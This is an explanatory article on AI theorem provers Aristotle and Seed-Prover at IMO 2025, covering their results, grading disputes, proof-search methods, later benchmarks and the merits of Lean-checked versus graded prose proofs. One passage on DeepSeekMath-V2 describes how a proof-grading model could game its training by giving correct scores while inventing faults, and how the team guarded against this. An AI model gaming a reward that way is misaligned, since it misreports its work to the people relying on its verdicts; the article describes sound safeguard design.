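# Harmonic's Aristotle, ByteDance's Seed-Prover and the case for machine-checked proofs after IMO 2025

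## What Harmonic and ByteDance achieved at IMO 2025

Aristotle and Seed-Prover are AI systems that write mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant for writing theorems and proofs as code that a computer can check. Harmonic, a young company in Palo Alto, California, built Aristotle. The Seed research team at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built Seed-Prover. In July 2025 both teams ran their systems on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the best-known mathematics competition for school students. OpenAI and Google DeepMind tried the same problems with models that wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose.

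Formal provers such as Aristotle and Seed-Prover attract interest because a reader can in principle trust a machine-checked proof without following it line by line. Harmonic made this its main selling point. In *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, it complained that AI tools were turning their users into "human verifiers" and offered Aristotle as the remedy.

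The IMO dates from 1959. Students sit six problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, three on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. Official graders, called coordinators, mark each solution out of 7 against an agreed scheme, so a perfect score is 42. In 2025 a gold medal took 35 points, the equivalent of five complete solutions. AI had come fairly close to gold in 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 points, a silver, after experts had translated the problems into formal languages and the systems had computed for two to three days (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

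### Statement, proof and kernel

A theorem in Lean has two parts, which even a toy example shows:

```
theorem eg : 1 + 2 = 3 := by
  norm_num
```

The text before `:=` is the formal statement, which is the claim without its proof (`eg` is only a name). The proof after it is a single command, `norm_num`, which makes Lean work out the arithmetic and assemble a full proof from basic logical steps. Lean's kernel, a small core program, then checks that proof and accepts or rejects it. *Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer proof of the same statement, which first establishes 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + (1 + 1) = 3, and the kernel accepts that too. If the 3 in the statement were changed to a 4, the kernel would reject any proof. The kernel checks only whether a proof establishes its statement, so people still have to judge whether the statement is the one they meant to prove.

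Most mathematics needs far more than arithmetic, so Lean users draw on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and proved theorems that human experts review. Mathlib provides the `norm_num` command and the definitions of real and prime numbers that several of the 2025 problems need.

In Lean, an author can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. Lean accepts the file with a warning and records that the theorem depends on `sorryAx`, a special axiom that can prove any statement. In *Aristotle*, Achim, Best, Der and colleagues (2025) counted a problem outside geometry as solved only when the finished Lean proof contained no `sorry`.

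### Four entries under different conditions

| System | Form of proof | Problems solved | Time taken | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's experimental reasoning model | Prose | 5 (35 points) | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Three former IMO medalists, for OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think | Prose | 5 (35 points) | Within the 4.5-hour limit | IMO coordinators |
| ByteDance's Seed-Prover | Lean, with a separate geometry engine | 4 by the deadline (30 points), a fifth later | Three days, then four more for the fifth | Lean and the geometry engine; ByteDance reports a score certified by the IMO |
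| Harmonic's Aristotle | Lean, with a separate geometry engine | 5 (no official score) | Days; Harmonic's announcement gives no figure | Lean and the geometry engine, run by Harmonic |

OpenAI announced first, on July 19, just after the closing ceremony. Its researchers reported that the model read the official problems and wrote proofs without tools or internet access, and that three former medalists graded the proofs independently, then agreed on every mark. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the IMO had written about two months earlier to ask whether the company would enter a formal version of the contest, in Lean, and that OpenAI had declined because it was working on reasoning in natural language.

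Google DeepMind followed on July 21. Luong and Lockhart report that Gemini also worked from the official problem text, though the team had given it good solutions to other problems and some general hints for IMO questions. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, an essay by the mathematician Emily Riehl, cites him as saying that the IMO could not validate any company's methods, the amount of computing it used or the absence of human help.

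Even the word "official" is disputed. A volunteer who helped to set and grade the 2025 problems wrote in *IMO 2025* (2025) that claims of official grading were "misrepresentations at best", since consulting a few coordinators is very different from using channels endorsed by the whole grading body. A coordinator made a similar point in *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, adding that no formal agreement governed AI participation. Dolinar's statement makes it hard to dismiss Google's score as the informal opinion of a few graders, but the complaint about missing rules still holds, and it also applies to ByteDance's certified score.

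### ByteDance's silver and its fifth proof

On July 23, ByteDance Seed (2025) announced an IMO-certified score of 30 points, a silver medal, and said it had confirmed the score with the IMO Committee before publishing. Google DeepMind's formal systems scored two points less in 2024 under broadly similar conditions. Seed-Prover's marks and the effort it needed varied considerably between problems.

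| Problem | Official points | Time | Length of Lean proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (combinatorics) | 2 | Incomplete at the deadline; four more days | 4,000 lines |
| 2 (geometry) | 7 | Two seconds | No Lean proof |
| 3 (number theory) | 7 | Three days | 2,000 lines |
| 4 (number theory) | 7 | Three days | 4,000 lines |
| 5 (combinatorics and algebra) | 7 | Within one day | Not given |
| 6 | 0 | No solution | None |

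ByteDance Seed says the proof of Problem 5 differs from the human solutions in circulation. For Problem 1, the system found a correct construction during the contest but not a full proof. The construction presumably earned the two points.

The IMO committee required companies to submit their proofs by July 18, and Seed-Prover finished Problem 1 after that date, so published accounts of its result disagree. In their abstract, Chen and colleagues write that they took part in IMO 2025 and fully proved five of the six problems, but their table of results lists four out of six, with five "post-competition". Achim and colleagues, at Harmonic, credited Seed-Prover with a gold-medal score, based on five full solutions at 7 points each, for a total of 35. But a student would get no points for a solution handed in four days late, and the late proof didn't count toward Seed-Prover's official score either.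 Its contest result was therefore silver, though the fifth proof is good evidence of what the system could prove given a week.

### Harmonic's gold

On July 28, Harmonic announced that Aristotle had solved five of the six problems, all but Problem 6. The "gold medal-level" label is Harmonic's own. Google and ByteDance both put IMO certification near the top of their announcements, but Harmonic's announcement mentions none. Its press release places Aristotle "among the first" AI models with a formally verified gold-level performance, without mentioning any grade from the IMO. Harmonic said the proofs did not need human checking. Riehl, too, wrote only that Harmonic "posted" its proofs, but credited ByteDance with a silver-medal level performance.

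Nothing Harmonic published on July 28 claims a mark from the IMO organizers. The date might suggest some contact with them, because Mikhail Samin, a critic of OpenAI's early announcement, wrote that the companies cooperating with the IMO had agreed to publish on that day or later. But agreeing on a date would not mean that Harmonic had received a mark.

The missing certificate matters little for the Lean proofs themselves, since anyone can download the files and run them. It matters more for the timing. Harmonic went public ten days after the deadline that ByteDance had to meet, and neither its announcement nor its press release gives a solving time or a submission date. Riehl reports only that both formal systems needed days. ByteDance also had five solutions by the time it published, five days before Harmonic did. So the headline comparison, five problems for Aristotle against four for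 Seed-Prover, may only reflect that ByteDance's count stopped at the July 18 deadline and Harmonic's did not.

### What people did first

Human experts translated all the exam problems into formal statements for ByteDance, and the Harmonic team did the same by hand for Aristotle. Achim and colleagues stress that this was the only formalization people did. Aristotle itself translated the many lemmas, or intermediate results, in its proofs.

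Problem 5 illustrates the work involved. Two players, Alice and Bazza, take turns choosing nonnegative real numbers. On her turns Alice must keep the sum of all the numbers so far at or below λ times the turn number, and on his Bazza must keep the sum of their squares at or below the turn number. A player who cannot move loses, and the question is which values of λ let each player force a win. A student can start working from this description, but the translators who wrote the statement file in Harmonic's public repository first had to define a strategy, as a function from the earlier moves to the next number. Then they defined the sequence that two strategies produce together, a valid move, and what it means for a strategy to win. Their Lean version counts turns from zero, so Alice moves on the even turns rather than the odd ones.

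Different translators will state the same problem differently, and some versions may be easier to prove than others. In *IMO 2025 problem statements*, a thread on the Lean community's chat forum, Myers (2025) published neutral Lean versions of the problems on July 16 and argued that AI teams that did not share a common version deserved criticism for evading comparison. Another participant, Ralph Furman, wondered how much the translation of Problem 1 alone would matter, since it can be stated with points in the real plane or with whole numbers only. Harmonic chose the real plane. It used its own translations throughout, which is another reason to be cautious about ranking the two systems.

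### Finding the answer before proving it

Translation raises a second difficulty because, as Myers noted, all five non-geometry problems in 2025 required contestants to "determine" something, while Lean can check a proof only of a claim that is true or false. In Problem 3, for example, contestants had to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every positive integer n and every function f in a class called bonza, defined on the positive integers. The answer is 4. A person or program has to supply that number, and the formal statement is then, in effect, "4 is the least such constant".

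The proof then has to show that f(n) never exceeds 4n for a bonza function, and that no smaller constant will do. A single example is enough for the second part. Harmonic's file uses a bonza function that equals 1 at odd numbers, 4 at even numbers not divisible by 4, and 16 at multiples of 4. At n = 4 its value is 16, which is four times n. If the proposed answer had been 3, the formal statement would have been false and no search would have found a proof.

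The neutral versions that Myers wrote leave the answer open, with two `sorry` placeholders for a solver to fill, one for the answer and one for the proof. If a problem asks for a set of values, a solver could fill the first by restating the question ("the set of all k with this property"), which would make the proof trivial. A person therefore still has to judge whether the answer does more than restate the question.

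Both companies used a language model to find the answers. ByteDance had Seed1.6-Thinking, another of its models, propose candidates before the experts translated the problems. Harmonic used a language model with basic mathematical programming tools. When Meiburg (2025) shared the company's proofs in *Harmonic*, a thread on the same forum, Joseph Myers asked whether Aristotle had received the problems in "easy mode, with the answer included". The repository suggests that the part of the system that writes the Lean proof did receive them that way. Harmonic's statement files for Problems 1, 3, 4 and 5 include the answers and have `sorry` only in place of the proof, while the file for Problem 6 has `sorry` in place of both. According to Achim and colleagues, however, those answers came from a model rather than a person, so the system as a whole did find them. People at both companies translated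 the problems into Lean, a step that OpenAI's and Google's models did not need.

### Problem 2 and the claim about Lean

Both companies handled Problem 2, the geometry problem, differently from the others. Chen and colleagues explain that Lean had too little support for olympiad geometry, so ByteDance built a separate engine, Seed-Geometry, with its own language for describing diagrams. It solved Problem 2 two seconds after receiving a human-written formulation. ByteDance Seed links to Lean files for Problems 1, 3, 4 and 5, and to a PDF for Problem 2.

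Harmonic was less clear in its announcement, which said that every solution Aristotle generates is "formally verified down to foundational axioms using the Lean4 proof assistant". That is not true of Problem 2. Achim and colleagues describe a geometry solver that works outside Lean, and Harmonic's *Introducing Yuclid+Newclid 3.0* names the two programs in its title as "the systems responsible for our success on Problem 2". A machine did check the solution, but it used the geometry software's own rules and algebra rather than Lean's kernel.

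The repository supports this. Harmonic promises Lean statements and proofs for Problems 1 to 5 in its introductory note, but the file that loads the collection lists proofs only for Problems 1, 3, 4 and 5. It also lists bare statements for those four and Problem 6, but nothing for Problem 2. If we count only proofs checked in Lean, Aristotle solved four problems, and Seed-Prover solved three by the July 18 deadline and a fourth after it.

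## How Aristotle and Seed-Prover find proofs

After translation, each company had Lean files with `sorry` in place of the proofs. Aristotle fills in a missing proof a few commands at a time, searching among the possible next steps. Seed-Prover writes a whole proof, sends it to Lean and revises it if Lean rejects it. Achim and colleagues consider this the most fundamental difference between the systems.

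### Aristotle's search

In Lean, a goal is a claim that still needs a proof, together with the facts available for proving it. A tactic is a command, such as `norm_num`, that either finishes a goal or replaces it with new ones. Aristotle's language model, which had over 200 billion parameters in the IMO run, reads the current goal and the steps that led to it, then proposes the next tactic or a short sequence of tactics. Lean executes the proposal and returns any goals that remain. The same model estimates how promising each goal is.

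To prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, a prover could split the claim into two subgoals, one for even n and one for odd n. It could also rewrite n² + n as n(n + 1) and finish the proof with a known theorem about consecutive numbers. A goal needs only one successful step, but the split succeeds only if both subgoals have proofs.

Different sequences of steps often lead to the same goal. Aristotle merges two goals when their claims, available facts and variable names all match, so it doesn't prove the same thing twice. This turns the search tree into a graph, which is why Harmonic calls the method Monte Carlo graph search.

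To choose the next step to explore, Aristotle uses a variant of PUCT (Predictor Upper Confidence bound applied to Trees), a formula best known from DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero. In the standard form, the search takes the step a from goal s that has the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here Q(s,a) is the average value the search has found for the step, and P(s,a) is how highly the model rated it beforehand. N(s) counts visits to the goal, and N(s,a) counts trials of this step. The constant c sets the weight given to exploration.

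Suppose, with invented numbers, that c = 1 and the search has visited a goal 16 times. It has tried step A 15 times, with Q = 0.6 and P = 0.8, and step B once, with Q = 0.5 and P = 0.2. Then A scores 0.6 + 0.8 × 4/16 = 0.8, and B scores 0.5 + 0.2 × 4/2 = 0.9. The search tries B, even though A has the higher value and prior, because a single trial is weak evidence about B. If B's average is still 0.5 after the second trial, its score drops to about 0.77, just below A's 0.81, and the search goes back to A.

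Harmonic's variant obtains P by sampling many steps from the model and counting how often each one appears. The model's probability for a step's exact text would be a worse guide, because it is too low for steps that can be worded in several equivalent ways.

When the chosen step leaves several subgoals, Aristotle reverses this preference and works first on the subgoal with the lowest lower confidence bound, which is its estimated value minus a margin for uncertainty. If step B leaves two subgoals with bounds of 0.8 and 0.3, the search works on the second. If that subgoal can't be proved, step B fails even if the other can, and any time spent on the easier subgoal would have been wasted.

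The search can also try to prove the negation of a goal. If it succeeds, the goal is false, and the search can abandon every step that depends on it. This is useful because many of Aristotle's goals are lemmas written by a language model, and some are false. Outside the contest, Aristotle produced counterexamples to four exercises in the Lean version of Terence Tao's real analysis textbook.

### From prose to lemmas and back

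The search can prove many olympiad problems on its own, but for the IMO, Harmonic placed it inside a larger loop. A language model first writes an informal proof, then reorganizes it into a sequence of lemmas with very short proofs and translates the lemma statements into Lean. If Lean returns errors, the model corrects the translations. The search then tries to prove the lemmas before the theorem, and it can use any lemma it has already proved.

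If the theorem remains unproved, the system marks each lemma as proved or unproved and prompts the model for a new list that keeps the proved ones. The prompt instructs the model to consider whether the whole strategy is wrong, or is sound but has steps too large for the search. In Problem 4, this loop corrected an error in the original prose argument.

Harmonic ran many copies of the loop in parallel and repeated it several times. It also retrained the model during the contest, which is called test-time training. After a round of failed attempts on a problem and its lemmas, the team trained the model on records of those searches and tried again. What the model learned from one proof outline could then help it prove lemmas from another. Achim and colleagues write that retrained models had already solved difficult problems that the original model could not solve with the same amount of search,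 and that retraining sped up the work on lemmas at the IMO. They give no figures for these gains, so it is hard to judge how much of the result depended on them.

The ordinary training before the contest followed a similar cycle. Harmonic collected a large set of mathematical statements, too many to translate into Lean by hand, so it used an AI system to translate them (autoformalization). It ran the search on the translated statements, then trained the model to propose steps like those in the successful, nontrivial proofs. The model also learned to estimate how promising a goal is by comparing proved goals with nearby ones that the search had disproved or failed to prove.

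### Aristotle's routes through Problems 1 and 3

Problem 1 concerns n lines that together cover a triangular array of points. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to the x-axis, the y-axis or the line x + y = 0. Contestants must determine how many of the lines can be sunny. A typical human proof uses the fact that a line crosses at most two sides of a triangle, which is obvious from a picture but cumbersome to state and prove in Lean.

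Aristotle instead used an algebraic argument based on derangements, which are rearrangements that leave nothing in its original place. For example, 2, 3, 1 is a derangement of 1, 2, 3, but 3, 2, 1 is not, because the 2 has not moved. By examining points up to n = 5, Aristotle found an explicit counterexample that ruled out the construction for all larger n. The proof was unlike most human proofs the Harmonic team had seen, which suggests that how easily an argument can be written in Lean can influence the mathematics a formal prover finds.

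In Problem 3, a function f is bonza if f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a) for all positive integers a and b. Early in its work, Aristotle defined the set S of primes p for which f(p) > 1. The set isn't part of the problem statement, but several lemmas in the final proof use it. S contains every prime for the bonza function f(n) = n, but only 2 for the function in Harmonic's file with f(4) = 16. So the set separates functions that behave very differently, as a person might do before treating them case by case.

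### Seed-Prover's lemmas and revisions

Seed-Prover also works through lemmas, but it writes them into the proof file itself, ahead of the main theorem. A toy version looks like this:

```
lemma step1 : 1 + 1 = 2 := by norm_num
lemma step2 : 2 + 1 = 3 := by norm_num
theorem eg : 1 + 2 = 3 := by
  linarith [step1, step2]
```

The command `linarith` derives the result from the two lemmas listed after it. Lean can check each lemma separately, so a failed attempt may still produce useful ones. Seed-Prover stores these in a pool and can combine lemmas from different attempts.

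ByteDance trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model practices a task and learns from a numerical reward. The reward was 1 if Lean accepted the proof of the formal statement and 0 otherwise, with a penalty for skipping the lemmas. The team removed problems the model already solved more than a quarter of the time, and had the system generate easier variants of those it could not solve. The training prompts included a random mixture of extra material, such as prose hints, failed attempts and Lean's error messages, so that the model would learn to use them when revising a proof.

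On a new problem, Seed-Prover runs in one of three settings.

| Setting | What the system does | Budget | IMO problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Revises whole proofs using Lean's messages and its own summaries | 8 to 16 attempts with up to 8 to 16 revisions each; 1 to 2 hours | 2022 Problem 2 |
| Medium | Also runs a separate light search on each difficult lemma | 8 attempts with up to 8 revisions for each such lemma | 2025 Problem 5 |
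| Heavy | Builds up a large stock of proved facts, then runs the medium setting | 5,000 initial conjectures; days | 2025 Problems 1, 3 and 4 |

The light budget amounts to 64 to 256 whole proofs. Chen and colleagues found that this was enough to solve Problem 2 of the 2022 IMO, whereas without revision the model needed 8,192 attempts, at least 32 times as many. This is only one problem, and the saving in computation is probably smaller because a revision has a longer prompt than a fresh attempt. Still, the gap is wide enough to show that Lean's messages help the model find a proof as well as certify it.

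In its heavy setting, Seed-Prover first generates about 5,000 conjectures about the problem without committing to a plan. For a problem about an unknown function, it might conjecture that the function is increasing, or periodic, or never takes the same value twice. It tries to prove or disprove every conjecture with the light setting, and each one it proves becomes a lemma. It then generates new conjectures that build on those lemmas.

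After several days the pool holds thousands of facts, most of them irrelevant to the final proof. The system ranks them by relevance, proof length and proof success rate, favouring lemmas with a low success rate because these often turned out to be crucial. It then uses a few hundred of the top-ranked facts in its attempt on the main problem. Aristotle's loop begins with a draft proof of the whole theorem, so it needs at least a roughly workable idea at the start, whereas Seed-Prover can accumulate useful facts before it has found one.

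### The two geometry engines

Both companies solved Problem 2 with programs that follow the general approach of Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry. Such a program starts from the facts in a diagram and keeps applying rules, such as those for similar triangles, until it reaches the desired conclusion or can derive no new facts.

Harmonic's Yuclid combines the rules with algebra on angles and lengths. It first tests numerically which rules hold in the diagram, so it can skip the others. It runs up to 500 times faster than the first AlphaGeometry. Harmonic also added equations for squared lengths, which let the program use Pythagoras's theorem.

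Solving many olympiad geometry problems requires adding a point or line to the diagram. In Seed-Geometry, a language model suggests these additions and the engine checks what follows from each one. ByteDance trained that model on more than 230 million generated problems. On a set of 50 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, Seed-Geometry solved 43, one more than AlphaGeometry 2.

### Seed-Prover's scores in 2025 and version 1.5

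The first Seed-Prover proved 121 of 155 past IMO problems. On PutnamBench, a set of problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, it proved 331 of 657, compared with 86 for the previous best system. It was weaker in combinatorics, proving 7 of the 14 past IMO problems in that subject, compared with 72 of 85 in algebra. It also solved only 30 of the 100 problems in CombiBench, a set devoted to combinatorics.

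In December 2025 ByteDance published a successor, which Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) describe in *Seed-Prover 1.5*. The new model submits one lemma at a time to Lean, instead of writing a whole proof first as its predecessor did. It keeps the lemmas that Lean accepts and can search Mathlib or run Python code between submissions. The training reward became 1 for a verified proof and −1 for a failure. During training, the success rate on practice problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while the average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10.

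ByteDance also added a second model that turns a prose proof into a Lean outline whose lemmas still contain `sorry`. The model earns a reward only if the outline has at least three lemmas, Lean accepts its structure, and a language model gives it a good score for quality. A model that writes prose proofs also checks the lemmas, and the outline fails if it finds even one to be false. The proving model then works on the lemmas in parallel. If a lemma is too hard, the system writes a prose proof of it and breaks it down again.

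Seed-Prover improved most in efficiency. According to ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025), the new proving model solved 359 PutnamBench problems without outlines, using about 0.4 GPU-days per problem. The original system had solved fewer with 18 GPU-days per problem. The full new system solved 580 of the 660 problems, or 88%, with 10 GPU-days per problem.

Seed-Prover 1.5 also solved the first five problems of IMO 2025 within 16.5 hours, with Problem 1 taking the longest. ByteDance Seed says the output was Lean code for all five, but the paper *Seed-Prover 1.5* credits Problem 2 to Seed-Geometry, as before. This rerun took place five months after the contest, and ByteDance calculated the score of 35 points itself.

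### Where the benchmarks stand now

Most of these scores are now well behind the best.

| Benchmark | Seed-Prover, July 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5, December 2025 | Best result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | 331 of 657 | 580 of 660 | 672 of 672 |
| FATE-X (algebra at PhD level) | 9 of 100 | 33 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| CombiBench | 30 of 100 | 48 of 100 | No comparable full-set score |

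Aleph Prover, a system from the company Logical Intelligence, had already solved 668 of the 672 PutnamBench problems by January 2026, according to a leaderboard reproduced in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026). Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that the system completed the set on August 25, after 28 faulty formal statements were corrected, at an average cost of about $74 per problem.

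CombiBench scores are harder to update. ByteDance found significant errors in the benchmark's formal statements and gave the 48% only for reference. It also listed the original Seed-Prover at 39% rather than the 30% first published, which makes the improvement look smaller. *VERITAS* (2026) reports that a system built on a small model later solved 17 of 55 selected problems, but that result is weak evidence of what the strongest systems could do on all 100.

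A team at Meta set the FATE-X record, and its result complicates explanations of why the 2025 systems succeeded. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose language models a simple program for working in Lean. The model edits a proof file, sees Lean's response after every edit and can search Mathlib. If a final check rejects the proof, the model gets a summary of the failed work in the next round. The program includes no instructions to plan, write lemmas or search a graph. Using it, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 670 PutnamBench problems in single runs and the remaining two with extra attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol used it to solve all six problems of IMO 2026.

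Moalla and colleagues also compared their program, h1, with more elaborate ones built on the same language model. One of these, Goedel-Architect, maps out the lemmas of a proof and assigns them to separate agents. Its best result over four runs was 597 PutnamBench problems solved, at an estimated $1.47 each. A single extended run of h1 solved 598 at $1.08 each.

Elaborate designs sometimes kept a small advantage. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) describes a system with separate agents for planning, checking and writing Lean. It solved 10 of 23 theorems at the level of PhD qualifying exams, and h1 solved 9 with the same model. But h1 solved 13 once the Meta team switched to that model's successor. The case for building such structure is much weaker today, though the weaker models of mid-2025 may well have needed it, and none of these tests included Aristotle or the first Seed-Prover.

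Aristotle's current standing is harder to establish. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* reports that, of 55 difficult Lean problems, its own system solved 27, Seed-Prover 26 and Aristotle 24. The problems appear to come from lean-eval, a public benchmark whose leaderboard Lean hosts. Axiom Math's Axiom Prover now leads it with 264 solutions. The organizer's introduction on Lean's site says that problems Aristotle could solve in a single query were usually dropped as too easy. The benchmark therefore leaves out much of what Aristotle does well, so trailing Logical Intelligence's system by three problems is weak evidence that Aristotle is the worse prover.

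### Informal reasoning in both systems

Both systems rely on ordinary prose for many of their ideas, though their companies present them as formal provers. Aristotle's model drafts proofs in prose, reasons in words before each step of the search, and writes comments beside its Lean code. At later steps it can see the comments but not the longer reasoning. Harmonic had to force the model to write comments early in training. Later, the reward for finding proofs was enough to keep it writing them, which is fairly good evidence that the prose helps the search.

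ByteDance moved further in this direction with Seed-Prover 1.5. The first Seed-Prover could use a prose proof if the prompt included one, whereas the full version of 1.5 starts by writing one. *Seed-Prover 1.5* says this is because, by late 2025, models that wrote prose proofs were well ahead of formal provers in both ability and efficiency. The paper still argues for using Lean, partly because Lean reliably checks every attempt a model makes in training, however many there are.

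For this reason, formal provers differ less from OpenAI's and Google's IMO entries than their outputs suggest. A formal prover needs a language model that can find the mathematical idea, so it should improve as language models do. The Meta team's results are consistent with this. When Moalla and colleagues replaced Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.6 Sol and changed nothing else in h1, its FATE-X score rose from 81 to 90, and the cost per problem fell to about a third.

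## Is a machine-checked proof better evidence than a graded one?

Aristotle and Seed-Prover draft much of their mathematics in prose, as OpenAI's and Google's models do. The larger difference is in how finished proofs are checked. An expert reads and grades a prose proof, whereas Lean's kernel checks every step of a formal proof and people check only the statement.

### The case for Lean

Harmonic argues in *Aristotle* that checking a complicated prose proof can be almost as hard for a person as creating one, and therefore considers formally verified reasoning central to using AI in mathematics and science. It had already complained in its IMO announcement that AI tools were turning their users into checkers. Emily Riehl makes a similar case in Scientific American. If a stranger sent her a prose proof, she would need hours to check it line by line, whereas with a proof in Lean she would only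 have to understand the terms in the theorem's statement.

A second language model could read the proof instead, but models can make the same mistakes. Riehl reports that every model she asked made the same subtle error about infinite-dimensional categories, a topic close to her own research. A model that makes this error would be poor at grading a proof that contains it.

The choice of judge matters even more in training, where a prover makes far too many attempts for any company to pay experts to mark them all, and a lenient model would reward arguments that merely sound right. Lean takes little compute to run and is much less likely to accept a wrong proof. Harmonic calls it a "reliable and fast reward signal", and ByteDance defends Lean on similar grounds.

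Harmonic's best example comes from Problem 4, which concerns infinite sequences of positive integers. Each term is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the term before. In one draft, Aristotle considered a term smaller than its predecessor and concluded that the sequence "becomes strictly decreasing", which it said was possible only if the sequence eventually became constant. But a strictly decreasing sequence falls at every step, so it can never become constant, and if its terms are positive integers it has to end. The draft used "decreasing" for three different things:

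| Meaning | Example | In Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Falls at every step | 9, 7, 4 | `∀ n, a (n+1) < a n` |
| Never rises | 9, 7, 4, 4, 4, … | `∀ n, a (n+1) ≤ a n` |
| Falls at least once | 9, 7, 8, … | `∃ n, a (n+1) < a n` |

A writer can shift between meanings in prose, but a Lean lemma has to state one of them. Aristotle repaired the argument while formalizing it and kept the main idea. The example illustrates well how Lean requires precision, but it is weak evidence against grading, because Harmonic picked it and a careful coordinator might have noticed the error too.

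But not all the grading in 2025 was careful. *IMO 2025*, a volunteer grader's account, describes how employees of an AI company brought laptops to the dinner after the closing ceremony and asked graders to mark the company's solutions on the spot. Another coordinator described similar requests and contrasted them with the normal procedure, in which coordinators work from a confidential marking scheme, hear from the team leaders and discuss marks with one another to keep them consistent. Neither account names the company or identifies a wrong mark. The accounts give reason to distrust marks given on the spot, but they don't show that expert grading fails when graders have enough time and the marking scheme.

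### The case for prose

OpenAI's and Google's models read the official problems themselves and finished within contest time, whereas both formal systems needed human translations and took days. Speed is better evidence of ability than of correctness. Reading the official text also matters for correctness, because a coordinator marks the proof against the question the IMO set rather than a translation that might have changed it.

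A prose proof can also help a reader understand why a theorem is true. Formal proofs are often long even when the idea is simple. Axiom (2026), a company that builds a formal prover, describes a counting argument that cuts a sequence at its peak and counts the possibilities on each side. The Lean version was 2,054 lines long and took 518 minutes to generate.

People therefore often write the prose explanation after the formal proof. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), mathematicians add an academic explanation to Axiom's formal proofs. Sothanaphan's *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) does the same for a Lean proof that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle produced together. A remark in the paper credits the mathematician Terence Tao with noticing that the argument's main constraint allows a stronger result than the one stated, which Lean's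 kernel would not detect because it only checks the proof of the stated result.

The argument about training has weakened since the IMO. In November 2025 DeepSeek published *DeepSeekMath-V2*, in which Shao and colleagues trained one language model to grade prose proofs and used its grades to train another to write them. The grader lists the faults it finds and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. It could learn to give the right score while inventing the faults, so the team also had a model check whether the listed faults were real. The proof writer also has to assess its own work, and gets a higher reward for reporting an error than for claiming that a flawed proof is correct. As the proof writer improved, the team ran the grader many times on new proofs and used the results to label difficult cases without human experts.

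DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. These results show that a model can judge prose proofs well enough to train a strong prover. But training can tolerate some wrong verdicts if most are right, while a mathematician who wants to build on a theorem needs the verdict on its proof to be right. Lean has a clear advantage for that purpose, provided that the formal statement is the intended one.

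### When the statement is wrong

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a simple example of a wrong statement in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A translator might write it like this:

```
theorem flt (a b c n : ℕ) (h : n ≥ 3) :
    a^n + b^n ≠ c^n := by
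  sorry
```

The symbol `ℕ` stands for the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. The statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed. The translator has to add the conditions `a > 0` and `b > 0` to repair it.

Someone would probably notice this mistake quickly, because nobody could replace the `sorry` with a proof. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the translator had added the two conditions but typed `n = 3` instead of `n ≥ 3`, the file would still be named `flt`, but the kernel would accept a proof for cubes alone, which mathematicians have had since the eighteenth century.

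Something similar happened with Erdős Problem 124 in November 2025, although the mistake was not in the Lean. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the hundreds of open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős stated some of them unclearly, and Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, gave Problem 124 to Aristotle, which found a proof within hours.

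The problem starts with a set of different bases d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. Bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. From each base we take a number whose digits in that base are all 0 or 1, so it is a sum of distinct powers of the base. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer is the sum of such numbers, one from each base. For example, 30 = 13 + 17 + 0, where 13 = 9 + 3 + 1 uses powers of 3, 17 = 16 + 1 uses powers of 4, and the number from base 7 is 0.

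This version has a short proof, which starts from a list of all the powers of all the bases in increasing order, beginning with 1. By a known result, Brown's criterion, every positive integer is a sum of entries in such a list, each used at most once, if no entry exceeds the sum of the earlier ones by more than 1. For any entry M and any base d, the powers of d below M add up to at least (M − 1)/(d − 1). The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so adding these amounts over all the bases gives at least M − 1, and the list meets the criterion.

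In a 1996 paper, however, Erdős and three co-authors had asked a harder question. In that version, the bases have no common factor, and the sums may use only powers from dᵏ upward, for any chosen k of at least 1. The restriction on powers removes every 1 from the list, so the short proof no longer works. Erdős left the restriction out of two problem collections in 1997, and Aristotle proved the version printed there. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now has a separate Lean statement for each question and credits Alexeev and Aristotle with the easier one.

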